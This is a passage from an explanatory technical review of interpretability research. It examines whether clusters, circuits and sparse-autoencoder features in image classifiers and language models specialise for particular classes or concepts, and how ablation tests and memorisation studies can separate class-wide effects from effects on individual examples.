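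Because $F$ can hide what an ordinary cluster does, they also reported an effect measure, the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the cluster's value and $\mu$ is the mean of its random groups. A result of 1 means no difference from random. The table gives both figures for clusters formed from the weights of the whole network.

| Network | Overall damage, $F$ | Class range, $F$ | Overall damage, effect | Class range, effect |
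|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 0.49 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.13 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The clearest result is from VGG-16, where removing clusters damaged the network overall without especially affecting particular classes. The $F$ of 2.54 for overall damage is about what we would expect if more than half of the clusters did more harm than all 19 of their random groups and the rest ranked at random. For class range, $F$ was 0.49, about half the value expected by chance, so the clusters tended to have smaller ranges than their random groups. The effect of 0.79 corresponds to a range about a third smaller than the random average.

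The CIFAR-10 network is an exception, with an $F$ of 2.12 for class range. Its effect measure was only 0.41, so a few clusters had unusually large ranges while the typical cluster's range was far below that of its random groups. The other three ways of clustering the same networks gave $F$ values of 1.27, 0.97 and 1.03. Across all the networks, class-specific measures were significant in almost none of the conditions.

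The range is a crude measure of specificity because it depends on the two most extreme classes. With the usual 50 test images per ImageNet class, one image changes a class's accuracy by 2 points, and among 1,000 classes, some will have extreme drops by chance, whichever group the researchers remove. This noise could hide a modest preference for one class, but it affects clusters and random groups alike, so it doesn't readily explain why the clusters scored lower.

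A second test, which didn't use ablation, had a similar result. For each cluster, Hod and colleagues generated an image that activated its neurons as strongly as possible. This method could activate a whole cluster more strongly than a random group of neurons, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related patterns. But the network's predictions for these images were generally no more concentrated on a few classes than its predictions for images generated for random groups. A cluster might respond to a texture or a shape that occurs in many classes.

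Clustering by weights worked about as well as clustering by activations, and the results for the smaller networks held with 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16. The failure to find class clusters is therefore unlikely to be due to the particular choice of similarity measure or number of clusters.

### Networks trained to have separate clusters

Clusters in ordinary networks are poorly separated, and they may need to be more distinct before they can specialise. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, changed the training to separate them. They trained a small network for one epoch, divided a layer into clusters by spectral clustering, and then trained the network for ten more epochs with a term that discouraged connections between clusters.

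The term depends on clusterability, the share of a layer's connection weight that stays inside clusters. The 2024 version added up the weights themselves, so positive and negative weights could cancel out. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, squared them:

$$\text{clusterability}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{1}[i\text{ and }j\text{ in the same cluster}]}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}.$$

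Suppose a layer has weights of 3 and −2 inside its clusters, and two weights of 1 between them. The unsquared formula gives 1/3, which suggests that most of the connection strength runs between clusters. The squared formula gives 13/15, or 0.87.

Training then minimises the usual classification error minus a constant times the clusterability. With $k$ equal clusters, random weights give a clusterability of about $1/k$. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached only 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5, but training with the extra term in 2024 brought clusterability to 0.99. By 2025 the researchers had stopped searching for clusters, because they found that the starting clusters made no lasting difference. They instead divided each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons and let training adapt the network to the blocks.

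To test the result, the researchers switched off each of four clusters in turn, then left each one on alone, setting the missing activations to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network, cluster 1, the truck cluster from the opening example, was necessary and sufficient for trucks, and cluster 3 was necessary and sufficient for deer. Cluster 0 mattered most for ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds. The researchers speculated that all three share a pointed front end. They concluded that clusters specialise in particular labels.

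The network recognised more than 95% of the images in every class. It had one convolutional layer with 16 channels, followed by two layers of 64 units. A network that small would normally do much worse on new CIFAR-10 photographs, so the 95% is probably accuracy on training images. In that case, the test provides little evidence about how the network classifies new trucks.

The larger problem was that the first 2025 version reported class-by-class ablation results only for the clustered network, with no ordinary network as a control, although it did compare circuit sizes in both. The third version, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, added the same ablation test on an ordinary network. The clustered network was no more specialised than the ordinary one, and the researchers dropped the claim that modular training produces specialised clusters.

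Suppose switching off a block of 16 neurons in the clustered network lowers accuracy on trucks by 60 points and on other classes by 10. This alone wouldn't show that the training caused specialisation, because switching off 16 neurons in an ordinary network might also lower accuracy on one class by 60 points and on the others by 10. Meyes and colleagues had found that removing even random units can harm one class far more than another.

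The truck result describes what that cluster does in that network, but it isn't evidence that separating the weights into clusters also separates the classes. The clusterability term doesn't refer to classes, so a network can satisfy it even if each cluster can partly recognise all ten.

### Clusters in language models

Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on Wikipedia text with the clusterability term. In Pythia-70m, two rounds of training raised clusterability from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. Both starting values were slightly below chance. Training can therefore make the weights modular, but these figures don't measure what the clusters do.

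The researchers compared the modular GPT-2-small with one fine-tuned on the same text without the extra term. For predictions that each intact model got right, they tested each of the four clusters with the other three turned off. All four clusters failed individually on about 30% of these predictions in the ordinary model and about 1% in the modular one.

In the main text, the researchers treat this count as the number of clusters that a prediction needs, and conclude that the modular model usually needs only one or two. But an appendix explains that the count is the number of clusters that are not sufficient alone, so a count of one means that each of the other three can make the prediction without help. On that reading, for most predictions in the modular model, at least two clusters are each sufficient alone, and this redundancy is close to the opposite of specialisation.

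The third version adds Gemma, another language model, fine-tuned on chemistry text. It concludes that modular training did not make the clusters more specialised for a task in either the language models or the image classifiers.

### Smaller circuits and simpler computation

Smaller class circuits were one benefit of clustering that remained in the new comparison. To find the circuit for a class, the researchers removed connections one after another, keeping only those needed to recognise the class, and measured what share of the network's weights remained. Class circuits in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 61.25% more weights on average than those in the clustered network, with a range of 33% to 90% across classes.

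A circuit with fewer weights doesn't necessarily use fewer neurons. With four equal clusters, three quarters of the possible connections in a layer run between clusters, and the training pushes these towards zero. Every circuit that passes through the layer can then lose weights while using as many neurons as before.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this difference between weights and nodes after pruning DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Zhang deleted the 70% or 90% of weights that seemed least useful, then trained the remaining weights further to recover accuracy.

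Pruning made the weights more modular. Zhang measured modularity as the n-cut of shuffled copies minus the n-cut of the real network, so a larger gap means the network is more modular relative to chance. The gap rose from 0.27 in the original network to 0.54 at 70% pruning and 1.03 at 90%. When weights were shuffled only among the positions that survived pruning, the gap at 70% was only 0.33, so most of the added modularity came from which weights were pruned.

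Zhang then looked for class circuits. For each of 100 classes, a search found a small set of nodes that could reproduce the network's own decision about whether an image belongs to the class. Every node outside the set took its average value. A node was an attention head's query, key or value, or a single coordinate elsewhere in the network, and there were 74,160 in all. The search had the form

$$\min_m\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{error}(m,x)\big]+\lambda\sum_i\sigma(m_i),$$

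where node $i$ stays if its score $m_i$ is positive, $\sigma$ maps each score to a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping nodes.

Zhang took two precautions to make the networks comparable. First, Zhang limited how much the transformers could amplify their activations. Transformers rescale activations at many points, and when most nodes are missing, this can amplify the remaining ones and make a tiny circuit look adequate. Zhang also trimmed the circuits until they matched their own networks' decisions equally well, since a circuit can always be made smaller if it is allowed to be less accurate.

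The circuits in the original network contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, and those in the pruned networks were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. The pruned circuits had about a third as many weights as the original circuits at 70% pruning and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. The pruned circuits also shared no fewer nodes with one another than the original circuits did.

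The control was a network that had received the same extra training without pruning. Its circuits were 0.24 points larger than the original network's, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Without this control, the whole increase would have seemed to come from pruning. In a second transformer, DeiT-B, circuits did not get smaller either.

Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without recovery training, which damaged many classes, and then restored some of the weights. Restoring weights inside a class's original circuit undid most of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes helped far less. So the network has sets of nodes that matter especially to one class, but making its weights more modular does not make those sets smaller or more separate.

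### Features chosen for a class or concept

Tests that start with a class and look for its features have produced more specific effects. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) ran such a test on a vision transformer in *Modularity in Transformers*, using the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, such as fish, insects and reptiles. They scored each neuron by the ratio of its average activity on the chosen class to its average activity on a reference set, then removed the highest-scoring neurons until accuracy on the class fell by a target amount.

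With a target of 50%, related classes tended to lose accuracy together. Removing neurons for fish, aquatic mammals or reptiles also affected the other two, and the neurons for insects overlapped heavily with those for other invertebrates. Removing class A's neurons could harm class B by a different amount than removing class B's neurons harmed class A. With a target of 80%, the damage spread much more widely. The researchers suggest that the attention layers, which they left intact, supplied too strong a signal for a selective removal to block.

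Removing one of these groups harms the target class and some other classes, mostly ones that share visual features with it. The groups therefore do not encode one class each, but the damage is far from general. For example, a neuron that responds to scales or water could help identify both fish and reptiles, so removing it would harm both. The result would be stronger with a control that removed equal numbers of random neurons.

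The researchers selected neurons for each class in both the trained transformer and an untrained one, then measured how much the selections overlapped. The pattern of overlaps was surprisingly similar in the two networks, perhaps because similar images produce similar activity even in a network with random weights. Training changed the overlap between some classes. The two vehicle classes, for example, overlapped little before training and considerably more afterwards. Part of the apparent relationship between classes therefore comes from the images and the architecture, and only the change can come from learning.

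They also divided each layer into 96 clusters of neurons with similar input weights. The neurons they had chosen for a class were concentrated in particular clusters, more so in early layers than in middle ones. However, removing one of these clusters would have removed only some of the class's neurons, along with neurons not chosen for that class.

For the language model Mistral 7B, the researchers used kinds of text instead of image classes and aimed for a 20% fall in accuracy on each kind. As expected, removing neurons chosen for medical papers lowered scores on questions about medicine and anatomy. Other results were harder to explain. Removing neurons chosen for philosophy papers harmed predictions on European Parliament proceedings more than removing the neurons chosen for the proceedings did. Removing neurons chosen for computer code raised the score on abstract algebra to 118% of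 its original value.

Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, selected SAE features instead of neurons in POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. In the task they analysed, each mouse watched moving stripes with one of eight orientations and one of five temporal frequencies, and the transformer had to infer both from the mouse's brain activity.

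The researchers inserted an SAE with 192 features just before the output layer. Accuracy on orientation and frequency fell from about 45% to a little over 40%. Chance is 12.5% for orientation and 20% for frequency. To map each feature, they then weighted the model's predicted probabilities for every combination of orientation and frequency by the feature's activity. One group of 14 features, for example, was active only for stripes at 270 degrees.

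To ablate an orientation, the researchers set the features most active for it to zero. This impaired the model's ability to decode the variable associated with those features, which supports the labels. But the test conditions favoured this result, because the researchers chose the features using the model's own orientation predictions, and the SAE sits directly before the layer that computes those predictions. As with Flovik's *SALVE*, information about the classes is easiest to isolate at that point. The result doesn't show whether earlier layers of the transformer handle orientations separately.

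### Country and relation modules

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of SAE features that span many layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Each prompt combined a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city" in "The capital city of China is". They used 10 countries with three relations, 11 English words with three target languages, and 8 verbs with five transformations such as past tense.

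They found candidate modules in four steps:

1. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active at any word of the prompt.
2. Connect two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the words of the prompt have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of words in a large body of text.
4. Treat each connected group of remaining features as a candidate module.

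The prompts began with examples about Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, which helps separate features for China from features for countries in general. A feature that responds to any country would be active on all four names, while a feature for China would be active only on China's. Their activations would not be closely correlated, so step 2 would usually leave them unconnected.

The researchers set each candidate module to zero and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. For most prompts, two or three modules had much larger effects than the rest. They then chose by hand which module represented the country and which the relation, partly by looking at how zeroing it changed the answers. For words and verbs, they had to combine several modules. For countries and translations, they kept only the features that recurred across prompts with the same concept or relation.

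Written descriptions of the features were unreliable. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some modules for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland.

Removing each module affected a different part of the answer. Asked for China's capital, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of about 97%. Without the China module, the top answers were Madrid at 39%, Warsaw at 10% and Rome at 9.5%, so the model still named a capital, but not China's. Without the capital module, the top answer was "the" at 12%, followed by "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai", so the model kept information about China but responded much less to the request for a capital.

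The researchers also removed one module while amplifying another, using prompts worded differently from those that had produced the modules. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the amplified module.

| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

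For country facts, using only the most influential feature gave 83%, 83% and 75%, so the rest of the module contributed something. This baseline doesn't show how much effect a matched random set of features would have. After changing the features, the researchers also replaced each layer's activations with the SAE's output, which can add the SAE's reconstruction error to the measured effect.

The modules for countries were specific when tested by removal. Without the modules for one country and relation, the model still answered every question about other combinations and got 93% of translations right. Removing the verb modules lowered accuracy to 63% on other verb questions, 64% on translation and 73% on country facts, although none of those facts involved the removed verbs. The verb modules must therefore have included features with more general uses.

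A country module is not quite a class cluster, because it represents a country the prompt mentions rather than one fixed output. The China module, for example, supports "Beijing", "yuan" or "Chinese" depending on the question. The result still shows that groups of features can have specific effects across more than one prompt and answer.

### Why the results differ

| Study | How researchers formed the groups | Class or concept used in the choice? | Comparison | Specific effect? |
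|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hod and colleagues | Weights or correlated activations | No | Random groups matched in size and layer | Rarely |
| Golechha and colleagues, third 2025 version | Blocks made separate by training | No | Ordinary network | No more than in the ordinary network |
| Zhang | Search for nodes that reproduce a class decision | Yes | Other circuits, random nodes, network trained further without pruning | Yes, but circuits overlap |
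| Pochinkov and colleagues | Activity on one class against a reference set | Yes | Untrained network, for overlaps only | Partly, with harm to related classes |
| Freeman and colleagues | SAE activity matched to predicted orientation | Yes | Model before ablation | Yes, next to the output layer |
| Deng and colleagues | Co-active SAE features, then choice by hand | Yes | Single best feature, other questions | Yes for countries, weaker for verbs |

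Using the class to choose the features seems to matter most. A search for the neurons that affect how a network classifies trucks can find them even if they are scattered among many clusters. A method that groups neurons by their connections won't necessarily put these neurons together, and may group them with neurons for other classes that take part in the same step of the computation. Zhou and colleagues found small critical groups of channels by searching for damage to one class, while clustering by weights or activations seems to mostly miss such groups in similar networks.

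Choosing features this way also makes a specific effect less surprising. If researchers pick the neurons most active on fish and remove them until the network fails on fish, that failure follows from the procedure. The informative results are the effects on other classes and on images not used to choose the neurons. In Hod's test, however, a large class range would have been a discovery, because the clustering used no information about classes.

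The level at which researchers look also matters. Hod and colleagues clustered neurons throughout the network, including early layers whose edge and texture detectors serve nearly every class. Freeman and colleagues worked next to the output, where a network has to separate the classes to answer. Zhang's results show that modular weights and separate class circuits are different properties, so evidence about a network's weights can't replace evidence about its decisions. Finer units alone may not help much, since Li and Subramani found that SAE features were only about as specific as neurons.

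Whether researchers need an ordinary network as a control depends on what they claim. Hod and colleagues studied ordinary networks, so random groups from the same network were enough. Golechha and colleagues claimed that a change in training had produced specialised clusters, so they needed to compare against a network trained without that change. Among these studies, theirs gives the clearest evidence for any of the three explanations, because adding the control reversed the conclusion while the kind of network and the ablations stayed the same. The roles of selection and level are inferred from studies that also differ in their networks, their data and the number of features they removed. A direct test would compare equal-sized groups of features from the same layer of the same network, chosen with and without class labels.

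## Telling a class-wide effect from an effect on particular examples

Most of the ablation results so far are averages over a class, which can hide whether a cluster matters for every image or only for a few. Measuring the effect on each image, $\Delta_C(x)$, distinguishes these cases. This effect is the image's margin before the ablation minus its margin afterwards. A negative effect means the cluster made the image harder to recognise. A correctly classified image becomes misclassified when the effect is larger than its original margin.

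### Five trucks

In this invented example, a network classifies five truck photographs correctly. An experimenter removes cluster A, restores it, and then removes cluster B.

| Photograph | Margin before | Fall without A | Margin without A | Fall without B | Margin without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.1 | −0.1 | 14.2 | −11.2 |
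| 4 | 2 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.96 | −0.16 | 2.96 | −0.16 |

The average fall is 2.96 for both clusters, so reporting only the average would hide how they differ. Cluster A helps with every truck, and removing it flips four of the five answers. Cluster B matters almost entirely for photograph 3, and removing it flips only that answer.

The number of flips distinguishes the two clusters here only because the margins are small. If every truck had a margin of 10, removing A would flip nothing, but removing B would still flip photograph 3. Judged by flips, B would then look more important for trucks than A.

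### How widely an effect is shared

The median is a simple check, because one extreme image barely moves it. The median fall is 3.1 without A and 0.2 without B.

A participation ratio puts the spread into one number. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, use one to estimate what share of a dataset contributes to a given direction in a network's weights. The same formula works for the effects of an ablation on $n$ images:

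$$\Psi=\frac{\left(\sum_x \Delta_C(x)\right)^2}{n\sum_x \Delta_C(x)^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the effect is the same on every image and $1/n$ if only one of the $n$ images is affected. For the five trucks, it is 0.98 for A and 0.22 for B, close to the minimum of 0.20. The contributions that Bernstein and colleagues measure are never negative, but ablation effects can be. If removing a cluster lowers half the margins by 3 and raises the other half by 3, the ratio is zero even though every margin changed. A write-up should therefore also give the share of images with negative effects.

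An experimenter can use matched random controls to decide whether ablating a cluster affects a particular image. They could ablate 99 random sets and count the image as affected if ablating the cluster lowers its margin more than ablating at least 95 of those sets does. A cluster no different from the random sets would meet this threshold on about 5% of images, whereas a cluster with a class-wide effect should meet it on most of them.

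Sorting the images by effect can also reveal a cluster that needs a narrower label, such as the fire-engine cluster.

### Discovery images and new images

An effect that appears on most of the discovery set may still disappear on images outside it. A small decline is normal, because researchers chose the cluster for its scores on the discovery images, and some of those scores were high by luck. A large decline can have two causes, depending on whether the network was trained on the new images.

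Suppose the discovery set contains 100 trucks from the network's training data. The experimenter can then also measure the average fall on other trucks from the training data and on trucks the network never trained on.

| Discovery trucks | Other training trucks | Trucks new to the network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | The effect is class-wide |
| 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | The cluster fits peculiarities of the discovery set |
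| 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 | The cluster supports memorised training images |

The last pattern is easy to miss because the cluster would appear class-wide in a test on fresh training images. One cluster would have to support many memorised images, and there is some reason to think this can happen. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that examples interact while a network memorises them. Learning one can slow the learning of others, but positive interactions also occur, even between images of random pixels. So a network that memorises images does not necessarily store each image and label separately.

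Networks usually have larger margins on images they trained on, so the training images and the new images each need their own random controls. The sample of new images also needs to be large enough to include affected examples. If a cluster affects only 5% of trucks, a sample of 20 new trucks has a 36% chance of containing no affected trucks. With 100 trucks, the chance is below 1%. This assumes that the new images come from the same source as the old ones. Images of a different kind, such as sketches, are a harder test.

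### False positives on other classes

The cluster that pushes every image towards "truck" by the same amount would pass every check described so far. To detect it, the experimenter has to count false positives, which are images of other classes that the network classifies as trucks.

In another invented example, the test set has 100 trucks and 900 other images:

| | Trucks recognised | Other images called trucks |
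|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 95 | 45 |
| Without a cluster that always pushes towards "truck" | 70 | 9 |
| Without a cluster that recognises trucks | 70 | 44 |

Both ablations lower accuracy on trucks by 25 points. Removing the first cluster also eliminates 36 false positives, because the network now predicts "truck" less often whatever the image shows. Removing the second cluster barely improves accuracy on images of other classes.

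A cluster that recognises trucks can cause some false positives, for instance on cars with cargo beds. Removing it would then reduce the false positives among cars but hardly change those among cats. The experimenter should therefore count false positives separately for each class.

The margins of other images give more detail than the count, because a cluster that always pushes toward "truck" lowers the margin of any image whose closest rival class is "truck".

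Another check measures how often a randomly chosen truck image has a higher truck score than a randomly chosen image of something else. Say three trucks have scores of 7, 6 and 4, and three other images have scores of 5, 2 and 0. The truck scores higher in eight of the nine pairs. Removing a cluster that added 2 to all six scores leaves that count at eight. Removing a cluster that added 3 to the trucks alone leaves them with 4, 3 and 1, and the count falls to five. This check would therefore show no effect for a cluster that raises the truck score equally on every image, even if removing it had ruined accuracy on trucks.

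### Splitting an average effect into means and covariance

Researchers often estimate a feature's average effect from its average activity, without checking whether the feature is active on the images where it matters. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) work out exactly what this estimate omits.

Let $z(x)$ be an SAE feature's activation on input $x$, multiplied by the length of its decoder row. Let $g(x)$ be the output's sensitivity to the feature, meaning the rate at which the output rises as the activations move along the feature's direction. Removing the feature then lowers the output by roughly $z(x)g(x)$, which is the gradient-times-activation rule again. The average over inputs is

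$$\mathbb{E}[zg]=\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[g]+\operatorname{cov}(z,g).$$

The first term is the product of the average activity and the average sensitivity. The covariance is positive if the feature tends to be more active where the output is more sensitive to it, and negative if it tends to be less active there. Guo and colleagues subtract the output before ablation from the output after it, so both of their terms have a minus sign. In a language model, the terms are also summed over the positions in the text.

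For example, suppose a feature's activities on two images are 2 and 0, and the sensitivities are 3 and 1. The effects are 6 and 0, with an average of 3. The average activity is 1 and the average sensitivity is 2, so the product of the means contributes 2 and the covariance contributes the remaining 1. If we swap the sensitivities, the means stay the same, but the effects become 2 and 0. The average effect falls to 1 because the covariance is now −1.

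Guo and colleagues state the conditions for their result:

- The effect is a first-order estimate, which ignores any change in sensitivity as the feature's activation falls to zero.
- The activations, the change made by the ablation and the gradients have finite second moments, meaning that the averages of their squares are finite.
- The ablation leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place.
- The later layers compute the output as a smooth function of the activations, with no jumps in the gradient and at most polynomial growth.

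They don't assume that activations follow a bell curve or that features are independent. In their experiments, they apply the split separately to groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length.

The split is algebraic, so it also works for margins. The first-order estimate needs more care with margins, because a margin's gradient jumps when the highest-scoring other class changes. Many image classifiers also contain ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and cause further jumps in the gradient.

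### Why rare features are different

For a feature at one position, with nonzero means and some variation in both quantities, the relative size of the two terms is

$$\frac{|\operatorname{cov}(z,g)|}{|\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[g]|}=|r|\times \text{CV}(z)\times\text{CV}(g),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between activity and sensitivity, and CV is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. Rare activity makes $\text{CV}(z)$ large. If a feature has the same strength whenever it is active, $\text{CV}(z)$ is 1 for a feature active on half of all images and about 10 for one active on 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.3 and a $\text{CV}(g)$ of 0.5, the covariance is 15% of the product of means for the common feature and 150% for the rare one.

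The average sensitivity of a rare feature comes almost entirely from images where the feature is inactive. Removing the feature from those images changes nothing, so only the sensitivity on the 1% of images where it is active matters, and this can be very different from the average. But if the sensitivity is the same on every image, the covariance is zero however rarely the feature is active.

Guo and colleagues measured both terms for SAE features in four language models, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. The covariance was larger than the product of means for 52% of the selected features in GPT-2, 34% in Gemma-2-2B, 39% in Gemma-2-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the covariance reversed the sign of the estimate for 26%, 17%, 18% and 4% of them, respectively.

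These percentages are noisy because each group had at most eleven similar prompts. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers could distinguish the covariance from zero for about half of the features in GPT-2 but only about an eighth of those in the two Gemma models. In another selection, limited to features active at the last position on at least 10% of prompts, the covariance was the larger term for only 3% to 4% of features in the Gemma models. This fits the rarity explanation, although the two selections differed in other ways.

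The covariance helped predict the effects of real ablations. The researchers removed one feature at a time and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with two estimates, one using the sensitivity on that prompt and the other using the average sensitivity on similar prompts. Using the prompt's own sensitivity cut the average error from 0.054 to 0.026 in GPT-2 and from 0.032 to 0.009 in Llama, but only from 0.115 to 0.097 and from 0.091 to 0.082 in the Gemma models.

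The effect of one feature can vary a lot even among similar prompts. Removing a feature from Gemma-2-9B raised the probability of "Turkish" as the language of Turkey from 34.9% to 40.3%. Removing it also raised "Arabic" for Lebanon from 44.8% to 46.2%, and "Italian" for Italy from 62.2% to 62.9%.

If activity and sensitivity have a large positive covariance across truck images, the effect may come from a few images where both are high. But a covariance of zero doesn't show that the effect is class-wide. For example, if a feature's activities on two images are 2 and 0 and both sensitivities are 2, the covariance is zero, but the effects are 4 and 0, so the feature matters for only one of the images.

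Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this problem if the effects are still averaged. Guo and colleagues used some prompts to select sets of up to ten features, then removed those features on other prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets selected by estimated effect had larger average effects on the new prompts than sets selected by correlation with the output. But a set with a huge effect on a few prompts could have the same average effect as one with a moderate effect on all of them.

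### Memorised images and a handful of units

To study effects on particular examples, researchers can create them by mislabelling some training images, which the network then has to memorise. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* to find out how many units a memorised image depends on.

They trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels at random. They then tested 1,000 mislabelled images and 1,000 correctly labelled ones. For each image, they used a greedy search, which takes the best available step each time without looking ahead:

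1. Use gradients to find the unit whose removal should most increase the error on this image while keeping the average error on other training images low. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a whole channel.
2. Set that unit to zero.
3. Repeat until the network's answer for the image changes.

The researchers averaged the outputs over five versions of the image with random noise added, so that the search would not exploit tiny quirks of a single image.

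Changing the network's answer required removing an average of 5.1 units for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was about 10 points higher after the removals for mislabelled images than after those for correctly labelled ones, so the units behind a memorised answer mattered less to other images. This is consistent with Morcos and colleagues' finding that networks trained on shuffled labels lose accuracy sooner as random units are removed.

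The network's prediction for a correctly labelled truck probably depends on channels that also help it classify other trucks, so changing that prediction takes more removals and does more damage to predictions on other images. But the number of removals also depends on the original margin. If the network had smaller margins on mislabelled images, changing its predictions for them would take fewer removals even if those predictions depended on just as many channels.

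### Training a network to keep memorised answers apart

Maini and colleagues also developed example-tied dropout, which directs memorised answers to units chosen in advance. Some units in each layer stay on throughout training. Each training image also has a small set of memorisation units, which are on only when the network trains on that image. At test time, the researchers switch off all the memorisation units. On CIFAR-10, accuracy changed as follows:

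| Images | Before switching off | After switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images, by their wrong labels | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| Correctly labelled training images | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| New images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

Switching off the memorisation units had a clear example-specific effect. It removed nearly all the wrong labels the network had learned, and accuracy on new images improved. The network's answers then matched the wrong labels 3.1% of the time. Guessing among ten classes would match them 10% of the time, so the network was probably returning to the true class in many cases. Most of the supposedly correct labels it stopped giving belonged to images that were ambiguous, unusual or in fact mislabelled in the original dataset.

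The separation came from the training method, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary network stores memorised answers in separate units. An ordinary dropout network also learned 99.5% of the wrong labels, but it had no known set of units to switch off.

In ordinary networks, Maini and colleagues could not assign memorisation to a particular layer either. They reset one layer to its initial weights and retrained it only on correctly labelled images, leaving the other layers unchanged. With most layers, the CIFAR-10 network still gave nearly all the wrong labels it had memorised, although the retrained layer had not trained on the mislabelled images since its reset. The other layers must have contained enough information to produce those labels.

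### Memorisation across the layers of language models

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, ran a similar test on language models. They trained four small 12-layer models on 12 classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or judging whether a review is positive. They changed 15% of the training labels, so the models had to memorise those examples.

The most reliable methods tested were retraining layers on the correctly labelled examples and replacing layers with those of a model trained on the original labels. If the model then stops giving the wrong labels, those layers may have been important for memorising them. To check the methods, the researchers trained some models in which only two known layers could learn from the task with wrong labels. Retraining and replacing layers identified those two layers almost perfectly. Two other methods, one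 based on gradients and one on classifiers trained to detect mislabelled examples, ranked the right layer first only slightly more than 60% of the time.

In the ordinary models, changing a single layer usually removed the wrong label from less than 15% as many memorised examples as changing all 12 layers did. For the two tasks that the researchers examined most closely, completely undoing the memorisation required changing 7 to 10 layers.

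The models' internal activations also changed gradually. In the first layers, a mislabelled example's activations resembled those of its true class, and each later layer moved them closer to those of the class it was wrongly labelled as. Replacing the first six layers prevented this in every task, but replacing the last six did so in only a few. Early layers mattered more overall, but later layers contributed more in tasks where the model did better on new data.

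This need not conflict with the five units that Maini and colleagues found, since those units were scattered over several layers, and Dankers and Titov say their results about layers agree with the earlier ones. Dankers and Titov also studied the mislabelled examples as a group, and thousands of sentences together could depend on most of the network even if each depends on only a few units in two or three layers.

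A cluster in one layer might therefore contain only one or two of the units behind a memorised image. Removing it would lower the image's margin too little to change the answer, so a test that only counts changed answers would miss the memorisation. This is another reason to measure margins and to remove clusters in different layers together.

### Later attempts to separate memorised from general computation

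Work from 2025 and 2026 has found some separation in ordinary networks, but only under particular conditions. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) concludes that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed, though it finds directions related to reciting memorised data in some early and late layers.

Bernstein and colleagues look for directions in the weights instead of groups of units. Fisher information measures how strongly a network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, averaged over examples. A change that affects only one memorised example adds much less to this average than a change that affects many, because its effect is divided by the total number of examples. The researchers therefore kept the directions with the highest Fisher information in one layer, discarded the rest, and measured what the network could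 still do.

In one experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept about 45 directions in the first layer, accuracy was close to its maximum on ordinary training and test images, but the network recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, the same procedure didn't separate ordinary images from noise images, because accuracy on both rose together as the researchers kept more directions.

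In another experiment, they changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels. For a late convolutional layer, discarding directions separated memorised from general answers well only if the researchers calculated the Fisher information from correctly labelled images. The separation was weaker when they included the mislabelled images. Across the whole network, it failed. To get the cleanest result, a researcher would therefore need to know in advance which examples the network had memorised, which is often what they are trying to find out.

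The same method partly reversed a small transformer's memorisation of a fixed set of regression problems. Discarding directions in one layer of neurons made the model worse on the memorised problems but recovered about half of the performance it had lost on new problems through overtraining. Discarding directions in the adjacent attention layer only harmed performance.

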